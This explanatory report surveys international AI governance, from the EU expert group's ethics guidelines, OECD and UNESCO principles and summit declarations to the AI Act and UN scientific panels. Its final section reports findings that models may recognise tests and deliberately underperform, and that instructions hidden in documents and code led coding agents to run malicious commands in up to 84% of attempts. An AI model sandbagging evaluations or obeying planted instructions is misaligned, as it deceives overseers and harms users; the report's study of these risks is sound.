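# EU and UN AI Panels, Ethics Principles and Summit Declarations: What They Have Produced and Whether They Constrain Developers

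## The bodies, their documents and what counts as constraint

International AI governance consists of the principles, scientific reports, declarations, pledges and laws that governments and international organisations use to try to shape how companies build and release artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it dates from 2018 or later. That year the European Commission, the EU's executive, convened a group of experts to write ethics guidelines. The OECD and UNESCO then adopted principles, the UN set up two expert bodies, and from 2023 international summits produced declarations by governments and promises by companies. In 2024 the EU enacted the AI Act, a statute that places duties on the companies themselves.

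A developer is a company that trains and releases AI models (a "provider" in EU law), and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Only a handful of firms build frontier models, so the practical question is whether these documents limit what those firms do.

| Body | Dates, and state in early December 2026 | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | Began work in June 2018, finished in 2020 | Ethics guidelines and advice to the Commission |
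| OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies | Adopted its AI principles in May 2019, revised them in May 2024 | Principles that governments endorse |
| UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture | Adopted its recommendation in November 2021 | A recommendation to governments on the ethics of AI |
| G7, a group of seven large advanced economies | Began its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, updated the reporting framework in May 2026 | A voluntary code of conduct for developers and a format for reporting on it |
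| UN advisory body (High-Level Advisory Body on AI) | October 2023 to September 2024 | Proposals for new UN institutions |
| Summit series | Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026; next in Geneva, June 2027 | Declarations by governments, and company pledges |
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Dates from January 2024; has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Supervision of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act |
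| Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU | Opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024 | A treaty for states to ratify |
| UN Scientific Panel | Dates from August 2025; members serve until February 2029 | One scientific report a year, plus thematic briefs |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 experts, in office since 1 June 2026 for two years | Advice to the AI Office and alerts about systemic risk |

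The two scientific panels are easy to confuse. The UN's has 40 members and was created after the UN advisory body recommended it, having concluded that international talks on AI lacked a common factual basis (Minkara, 2026). It presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

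The EU's panel works for a regulator. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists the panel's subjects, which include model evaluation methods and systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The panel can also request information and formally alert the AI Office to such a risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office can open a case against a company, whereas the UN panel's report goes to a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts at most two days.

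The remaining processes are at very different stages. The G7 updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts a month later left out the Hiroshima process. The next summit will be held in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

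### Soft law and binding law

Most of these documents are soft law, meaning written norms that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Scholars disagree about how sharply soft law differs from hard law. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes a group of legal positivists who hold that a norm either binds or does not, which makes "soft law" close to a contradiction in terms. Other scholars treat hardness as a matter of degree.

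*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), the standard account of those degrees, measures a rule along three dimensions. Obligation is whether the rule legally binds anyone. Precision is how clearly it defines the required conduct. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given someone else, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply it. Each can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which states on both sides of the Cold War agreed on security and human rights, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

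Shaffer and Pollack reconcile the two camps by arguing that each view fits a different role. For a judge deciding a case, an instrument is either binding or not, while a diplomat drafting one has many ways to make it more or less binding in practice. Both views matter for AI, but a developer's lawyer will start with the judge's and ask whether the text places any legal obligation on the company.

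UN General Assembly resolutions do not legally bind AI developers. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and "may make recommendations" to member states or to the Security Council. It has power over the UN's own affairs, including approving the budget, apportioning the costs among members and creating subsidiary bodies. But it cannot legislate for states, and companies are not members.

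The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) establishes the UN Scientific Panel, limits it to non-military AI and asks for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The verb "requires" appears only in a paragraph on candidates for the panel, who must disclose their conflicts of interest. The resolution mentions the private sector once, when it encourages companies, states and foundations to support the panel's work through voluntary contributions. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which is easier when a text places no obligations on anyone outside the UN.

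A summit declaration is even weaker legally, because the governments that endorse it are not acting through a standing organisation. Twenty-eight countries and the EU joined the first one, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They resolved to build risk-based policies but did not commit to passing any law, and they recognised that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

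Even a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and a developer usually has no obligations under it until one of those states puts it into national law. An EU regulation applies without national legislation. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters.

### Four tests of constraint

A text constrains developers to the extent that it passes four tests:

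- **Addressee.** Does the text place a duty on developers, or on someone else, such as governments?
- **Precise duty.** Could an outsider tell whether a developer had done what the text calls for?
- **Checking.** Does anyone other than the developer have the job, and the access, to find out?
- **Consequence.** Does the text, or a law behind it, attach a cost to breach? Bad press doesn't count, since it can follow the breach of any promise.

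The duty and checking tests correspond roughly to precision and delegation in Abbott and colleagues' framework. The other two tests depart from it. The framework mainly covers what states owe, so a rule could score high on all three of its dimensions without applying to any company. Abbott and colleagues also leave coercive enforcement out of their definition, which is reasonable for relations between states, where it hardly exists. But developers operate under national and EU law, where fines are common, so the absence of a penalty is informative in their case.

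In the Bletchley Declaration, governments affirm that actors developing frontier AI "have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", through safety testing, evaluations and other appropriate measures. This identifies fairly well who is responsible. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who now chairs the EU Scientific Panel, observed in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* that these actors are mostly well-resourced technology companies. But the companies did not agree to the statement, and governments do not create a legal duty by affirming a responsibility.

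The duty to test doesn't specify which tests to run, how many, whether to run them before or after release, or what result should stop a release. A developer that tested for one afternoon and one that tested for six months could both claim to have met it. The governments agreed to keep cooperating and to meet again in 2024, but they gave nobody the task of checking what any company had done and set no consequence for falling short.

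The AI Act imposes a duty on much the same subject as the Bletchley declaration. Under *Article 55*, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "shall" evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Abbott and colleagues anticipated such pairs, observing that a declaration and a statute can have identical content and still be very different legal instruments.

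The sentence easily meets the addressee test because it places the duty only on the developer. It is only partly precise, since an outsider can tell whether a developer did adversarial testing and documented it, but "state of the art" leaves a lot open. Vague wording does less damage where someone has authority to interpret it. American antitrust law, for example, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves courts to decide which agreements qualify. Under Article 55, a developer can rely on an approved code of practice until a formal European standard exists. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Where nobody has such authority, as at Bletchley, the people a vague norm was meant to govern usually interpret it themselves.

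The European Commission's *Article 101* provides for both checks on developers and penalties. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and request that a developer take particular measures. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or supplying misleading information, so a developer can't escape its duties by blocking a check. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines.

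A provision's results on these tests can change even when its wording stays the same. Developers have had a legal duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for ignoring it until the AI Office's enforcement powers began a year later.

### Compliance and influence

The four tests concern texts and the institutions behind them, not what developers do. Abbott and colleagues deliberately separate legalisation from behaviour, because if "legalised" already meant "obeyed", nobody could ask whether legalisation makes people obey.

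Even when a developer's behaviour matches a declaration, the declaration may not have caused it. Shaffer and Pollack borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala between compliance, which means only that conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, or influence, which means that the rule caused the conduct. A developer that tests its models for dangerous capabilities is doing what the Bletchley governments wanted. But it may have been testing before they met, because its business customers insist on it, because it fears lawsuits, or because its own staff think the danger is real. In that case there is compliance without influence. Conversely, a company that starts testing because of a declaration, but does much less than the governments had in mind, shows influence without full compliance.

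Abbott and colleagues give the example of a road where drivers normally go 50 miles an hour. A limit of 55 is precise and every driver complies with it, but no one slows down. A sign reading "drive slowly" is vague, but if drivers take it to mean ten miles an hour below their usual speed, they will slow to 40. Abbott and colleagues don't think this is typical, because vague wording usually lets people interpret a rule in their own favour. But a text can pass all four tests and change nothing if it requires no more than developers already do, and one that fails them may still have some effect. Determining whether a text changed anything requires evidence of what companies did before and after it, and of what other pressures they faced.

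### Preparation or substitute

One of two broad views of soft law is that it prepares the way for binding law. States that are not ready to bind themselves can agree on vocabulary and aims, get used to them, and harden them later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational and had weak institutions behind it, but the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned much of the same material into obligations. Protection of the ozone layer developed in a similar way, except that the vague 1985 convention was already binding and the protocol that followed two years later added precision. Supporters of this view can accept that a declaration binds no developer today and still think it worth having.

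The other view is that soft law substitutes for binding law. Some who hold this view think soft law is often the better tool. In the literature that Shaffer and Pollack survey, its defenders argue that it is easier to negotiate and to revise under uncertainty, and that states will set more ambitious goals when they needn't worry about enforcement. These arguments have some force for a technology that changes month by month. Critics say that governments and companies use soft law to avoid binding law. Shaffer and Pollack go further and argue that states often promote soft instruments to undermine binding rules they dislike, especially where powerful states disagree about policy.

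The United States and the EU disagree about AI policy. In June 2026 the US president signed an order creating a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to frontier models. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Two months later the AI Office's power to fine developers took effect. Each view therefore seems to fit one large jurisdiction, though the EU is weaker evidence for the preparation view than it appears from the dates. The AI Act became law in 2024, after the Bletchley summit, but the European Parliament had already written duties for general-purpose models into its draft in June 2023, before the summit.

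## Ethics principles from the EU expert group, the OECD and UNESCO

The EU's ethics guidelines are useful for comparing the two views of soft law because the European Commission commissioned them and later proposed a statute on the same subject. The Commission asked its High-Level Expert Group on AI to write the guidelines for the people and organisations that build or use AI, and to advise EU institutions and member states on policy, including whether they needed new law.

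### How the expert group worked

The Commission chose 52 members from 28 countries, including academics, company employees, trade unionists and consumer advocates. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives the fullest inside account. The group met nine times in person before it finished the guidelines. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and released the final text on 8 April 2019. Under its rules, members were to seek consensus and vote only if that failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. Nobody did, although the first page carries a note that not every member agrees with every statement.

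The guidelines begin with four principles that the group drew from human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", which roughly means that people can find out how a system reaches its results. From these the group derived seven requirements for AI systems:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
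4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

By 2019 several governments and private groups had already published similar lists. The expert group wanted to go further, so it added practical questions under each requirement. Smuha writes that members had hoped to test the questions on a few real systems first, but the Commission had given them only nine months. They ran a pilot afterwards, from June to December 2019, with a survey and in-depth interviews. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, came out in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes it as a self-assessment checklist. A developer answers questions about its own system and doesn't have to show anyone the answers.

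On the four tests, the guidelines do well on addressee because they apply directly to developers, and the checklist makes them more precise than most texts of the time. But developers check their own compliance and face no consequences if they ignore the guidelines and checklist altogether. The group could not have changed this, because a Commission expert group has no power to make binding rules.

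The EU expert group's second document, published in June 2019, made 33 recommendations to the EU institutions and member states. According to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*, the experts opposed mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens. Smuha adds that they urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

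Some thought this was still too weak. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, the digital-rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, complained that the recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations of the EU High-Level Expert Group*, found significant deficits in them, including that they neglected the power that comes with owning the infrastructure of the digital economy.

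### Red lines and ethics washing

The guidelines were originally meant to include "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody in Europe should pursue. The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw them up. Klöver and Fanta describe what followed in *No red lines*, based on interviews with Metzinger and other members. Metzinger and Bergmann held workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pushed to delete the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

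Most subjects of the red lines survived as "critical concerns". Smuha points to a sentence under which a system "should not proceed in that form" if its developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. In his March 2019 slides, *AI at the service of society*, Metzinger acknowledged that such situations can arise but still counted the change as a defeat. He was right that it matters, because the new sentence lets each company judge whether an acceptable trade-off exists, even for citizen scoring, which a red line would have ruled out. A company that wants to build such a product will probably decide that one does.

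Metzinger published his objections in a newspaper article just after the launch. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints extracts in which he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also calls "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. The final guidelines address this objection by applying the phrase to the people and organisations around a system as well as to the system itself. His broader charge was "ethics washing". Times Higher Education reported a speech in which he told university leaders that companies organise and cultivate ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation.

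Yet Metzinger also called the guidelines the best text in the world on their subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with both his praise and his criticism. Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, however, so he isn't an independent source.

Good evidence supports the claim that industry had a lot of weight in the group. Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies and 26 once lobbying associations are included, which is exactly half the group. They count four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Smuha replies that the consensus rule stopped any one set of interests from imposing its views. That is true, but Metzinger's complaint is about what companies kept out. Under a consensus rule, a large bloc can keep a passage out much more easily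 than it can force one in.

Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the guidelines a breakthrough by a very diverse group and praised the pilot as a way to avoid unforeseen consequences of policy making.

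Industry was not responsible for every deletion. An earlier version had a section on long-term risks, including the possibility of AI systems becoming intelligent enough to act independently of people. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. It was reduced to a footnote. Smuha recalls that members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting, and that the split was not between industry and everyone else.

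The claim that the exercise was meant to delay legislation is harder to judge. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of law in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late, which gave companies some extra time. But Smuha points out that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission never declared a pause on new ones, and that its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days.

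In February 2020 the Commission published a policy paper rather than a bill. It had removed a moratorium on facial recognition that appeared in a leaked draft. Metzinger and another ethicist from the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The bill followed in April 2021 and became law in 2024. If companies hoped that ethics guidelines would replace regulation in Europe, that did not happen. The guidelines may have delayed the bill by some months, but nobody can say when it would have come without them.

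Access Now took a position between Metzinger's and Smuha's. In *Laying down the law on AI* it accepted the guidelines as a first step but criticised the group's composition. It also argued that lawmakers would find the principles easier to turn into regulation because the experts had based them on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That prediction can be checked against the AI Act.

### From the guidelines to the AI Act

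The European Commission says the seven requirements guided its legislative work on AI. The guidelines also appear in the EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's binding articles. Under recital 7, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements and describes them as "non-binding ethical principles", but the articles cover them more selectively.

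| Requirement in the guidelines | What became a duty | What stayed voluntary or fell away |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override it and stop it | Little |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and governance of training data | Privacy, which the Act leaves mostly to existing data protection law |
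| Transparency | Articles 12, 13 and 50: logs, instructions for users, and telling people when they are dealing with an AI system | A general duty to make every system explainable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: examining data for bias; Article 16: accessibility for people with disabilities | Diverse development teams and consultation of the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | A duty on developers of general-purpose models to document energy use | Nearly everything else |
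| Accountability | Articles 17, 43 and 73: quality management, assessment before sale, and reports of serious incidents | Compensation for people whom a system harms |

The requirements that most fully became legal duties are those that resemble ordinary product safety law. An inspector can check whether a system has a stop function or keeps logs much more easily than whether it benefits society. Lawmakers left social benefit, along with diversity in design teams, mainly to voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95. To address compensation, the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025.

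The Act is also much narrower than the guidelines. The expert group wrote its requirements for all AI systems, whereas most of the duties in the table cover only high-risk ones, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. A chatbot that helps people write letters should meet all seven requirements under the guidelines, but the Act may require its provider to do little more than tell users that they are talking to a machine.

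The red lines that the group deleted in 2019 partly came back in the AI Act. Article 5 bans certain kinds of social scoring outright. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing persons. Article 50's disclosure duty covers systems that operate in disguise. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes military uses. The long-term risks also returned in Recital 110, on general-purpose models, which mentions models that copy themselves and problems of keeping AI under human control. These are close to the risks that two members had threatened to resign over five years earlier.

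This supports the view that soft law prepares the way for binding law. The lawmakers named their source, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two texts. But they also had data protection law and decades of product safety law to draw on, and would surely have required something like risk management anyway. The seven requirements matter even less for frontier developers, because they account for only a small part of the duties on general-purpose models.

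### The OECD Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation

Neither the OECD nor UNESCO can pass a law to back up its principles. The OECD's members adopted theirs in May 2019, a month after the EU guidelines came out, and six other countries joined them, making 42 in all. Five principles for those who build and run AI systems cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Another five recommendations are for governments, on matters such as research funding and skills.

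The OECD Principles resemble the EU's list because the two drafting processes were linked. Smuha notes that several people sat in both expert groups, that the Commission took part in the OECD's, and that the OECD adopted the phrase "trustworthy AI". She considers the OECD text more abstract. For example, the EU guidelines require auditability for systems above a certain level of risk, and the OECD Principles have no equivalent.

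General principles can win support from countries that could not have agreed on a detailed text. In June 2019 the G20 group of large economies, including China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, though Smuha was unsure at the time whether the countries would put them into practice.

The OECD revised the principles in May 2024, after chatbots had come into wide use. Governments added references to misinformation and environmental sustainability, and strengthened the passage on safety by recommending that people be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm. The text remains a recommendation, and apart from collecting the voluntary reports that some companies file under the G7's process, the OECD doesn't check what developers do. Its most concrete effect on them probably came through the definition of an "AI system" that it adopted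 in November 2023. The AI Act's own definition, which determines what the law covers, closely follows it.

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, calls it the first multilateral agreement on AI ethics and says it covers 194 states. It goes further than the EU guidelines in one respect, stating plainly that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. But it is a recommendation to governments, including some that carry out mass surveillance, and UNESCO can't penalise them. The United States, home to most frontier developers, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

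The main practical result is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which UNESCO launched in December 2022 at the request of member states. It is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, meant to show a government how prepared it is and what it lacks. By 2025, according to ITU, UNESCO had "worked with nearly 60 countries", largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America.

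That figure covers countries at every stage, so fewer will have completed an assessment. More have followed in 2026. India released its report at the New Delhi summit (CADE, *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026), and Kazakhstan started its own assessment in May (AI Spectrum India, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*, 2026). An assessment may well help a ministry write its first AI law, but it places no demands on developers, and few of the countries in that first group have a company that trains frontier models.

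### Evidence on principles without enforcement

In 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues compared 84 of these documents. They found broad agreement on five themes: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But no single principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed widely on what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them.

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued the same year that agreement on principles would achieve little by itself. Many of the AI lists resemble the principles of medical ethics, which he said work because of conditions that AI development largely lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They have a long professional tradition and tested ways of turning principles into clinical decisions. They also face sanctions for misconduct, including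 losing the right to practise. AI developers work mainly for companies with duties to shareholders, and they don't need a licence that could be revoked.

Mittelstadt argues by analogy, whereas *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) directly tests a code's effect on software developers generally. The ACM, a large professional association for computing, says its code is meant to be a basis for ethical decisions. The study recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as a lead developer. Roughly half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it rested on the ACM code, and were shown a short version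 with a link to the full text.

Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas, on subjects such as collecting user data, reporting a colleague and being honest with customers. The experimenters took most of them from questions that programmers had posted online. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. The result for students was the same when the experimenters limited the code group to those who had opened the full text or spent at least 30 seconds on the page.

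One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who did not were willing to write such software.

This doesn't prove that codes have no effect, because the sample was too small to detect moderate ones. In a dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, against 50% of those without it. That gap wasn't statistically significant once the experimenters corrected for running many tests, and there was hardly any gap among students, so it may well have been chance. The comparison group had also been told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measures what a written code adds to that message. And participants reported what they would do in a questionnaire,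 without a boss, deadline or bonus to influence them.

Earlier research was mixed too. McNamara and colleagues list six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. The experiment therefore does not show that principles never influence anyone. But it is a fair test of the simplest use of a code, which is to give it to developers and do nothing more, and that did not work.

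News of a real scandal may have worked better than the ACM code. When the experimenters asked afterwards whether the students had recognised any news stories, nineteen mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more likely to agree to write it. The experimenters had not assigned this knowledge at random, so the difference may arise because students who follow the news are more careful. Still, unlike the ACM code, the scandal had a visible cost, about $30 billion to Volkswagen by 2017.

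## Expert assessments by UN panels and the International AI Safety Report

In an expert assessment, a group of scientists reviews the studies on a technology and tells governments what conclusions they support. The assessment contains no instructions for developers, and can constrain them only if a lawmaker, regulator or judge relies on it.

### How experts produce an assessment

The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Member governments agree on the mandate and the outline of each report. They also nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected scientists pick the authors from these nominees. The authors review published research rather than doing their own, and grade how confident they are in each main finding. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Before publication, government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers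 line by line, though the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the evidence. A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Line-by-line approval is slow, and *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls it the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. But a government that has approved a text finds it harder to dismiss that text later as someone else's opinion. It can still do so, though. The United States approved IPCC summaries for decades, then announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC.

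All three of the main international assessments of AI did without government approval.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Output | What governments do with drafts | Policy recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments nominate, elected scientists choose | A set of reports every six to seven years | Comment, then approve the summary line by line | None |
| UN advisory body | UN Secretary-General | One interim and one final report | No approval | Seven |
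| International AI Safety Report | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Their nominees comment, the writers decide | None |
| UN Scientific Panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | A yearly report, plus briefs | No approval | None |

### The UN advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the advisory body in October 2023 with 39 members from governments, universities, companies and civil society. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish government official who helped negotiate the AI Act, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

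*Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of the UN's advisory body on AI, was closer to a policy commission's report than to a scientific assessment. The body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them. Most of its recommendations therefore concern which countries have a say in AI governance and which receive help.

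| Recommendation | What the UN did with it |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 |
| A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year | The Assembly created a yearly one in the same resolution |
| An exchange for AI standards | In 2024 the Assembly only urged standards bodies to work together |
| A network to build countries' AI capacity | In July 2026 Guterres was still promising proposals on capacity |
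| A global fund for AI | Still a proposal from the Secretary-General in July 2026 |
| A global framework for AI data | The Assembly passed data governance to a UN working group |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office for digital technology in general, which also coordinates the panel's secretariat |

The UN has clearly carried out two of the seven recommendations, a panel and a yearly meeting. These were the cheapest and least intrusive, since they need little money and take no power from any government. The fund, which would need a lot of money, has moved slowly. Carrying out all seven would still not have constrained developers, because none of them places a duty on a company. The members discussed an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend one.

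### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a separate scientific report and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK runs and pays for the secretariat. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the chair decides the scope and picks the writers. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide the final text. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have also reviewed drafts.

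The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI. It assesses what these systems can do, what risks they create and how well people can manage those risks. This focus makes it the most relevant of the assessments for frontier developers.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, appeared in January 2025. It sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and generally recorded where experts disagreed. On the possibility of people losing control of AI, for instance, it states that "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*.

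The edition also popularised the phrase "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on weak evidence may write rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened. The dilemma is worse for AI because capabilities can change a lot between the start of a study and its publication.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. At the New Delhi summit, Bengio was asked what had changed in a year and pointed to AI agents, which work for long periods with little supervision and have access to the internet and people's credentials (summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a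 renewal.

### The UN Scientific Panel and the vote on its members

The advisory body wanted a panel with a broader membership and subject than the Safety Report's. Under Resolution 79/325, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from any one country. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* explains that one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

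More than 2,600 people applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Guterres put a list of 40 to the General Assembly, which approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the selection nontransparent and said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, according to the Inquirer. The United States also complained of "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate", according to Euronews.

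Governments cede no authority to the panel, and the United States had let the resolution creating it pass without a vote six months earlier. Two of the panel's 40 members are American. The objection still matters because most frontier developers are American companies, and federal officials are unlikely to cite a panel that their government voted against.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

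The members first met in March 2026, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and had a report ready by 1 July. They managed this with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), to give the UN panel its full name, arranged its findings in seven domains:

1. AI science and where it is heading
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture
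3. the economy
4. security, infrastructure and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. management, governance and reliability

The panel mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities and that outsiders have trouble measuring either. Developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, and no outside body verifies the results against a common standard.

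The tests are also becoming less useful. A model may have memorised the published answers. On a growing number of tests, the best models score close to 100%, so their scores no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and might deliberately do worse. The panel also cites a study in which attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

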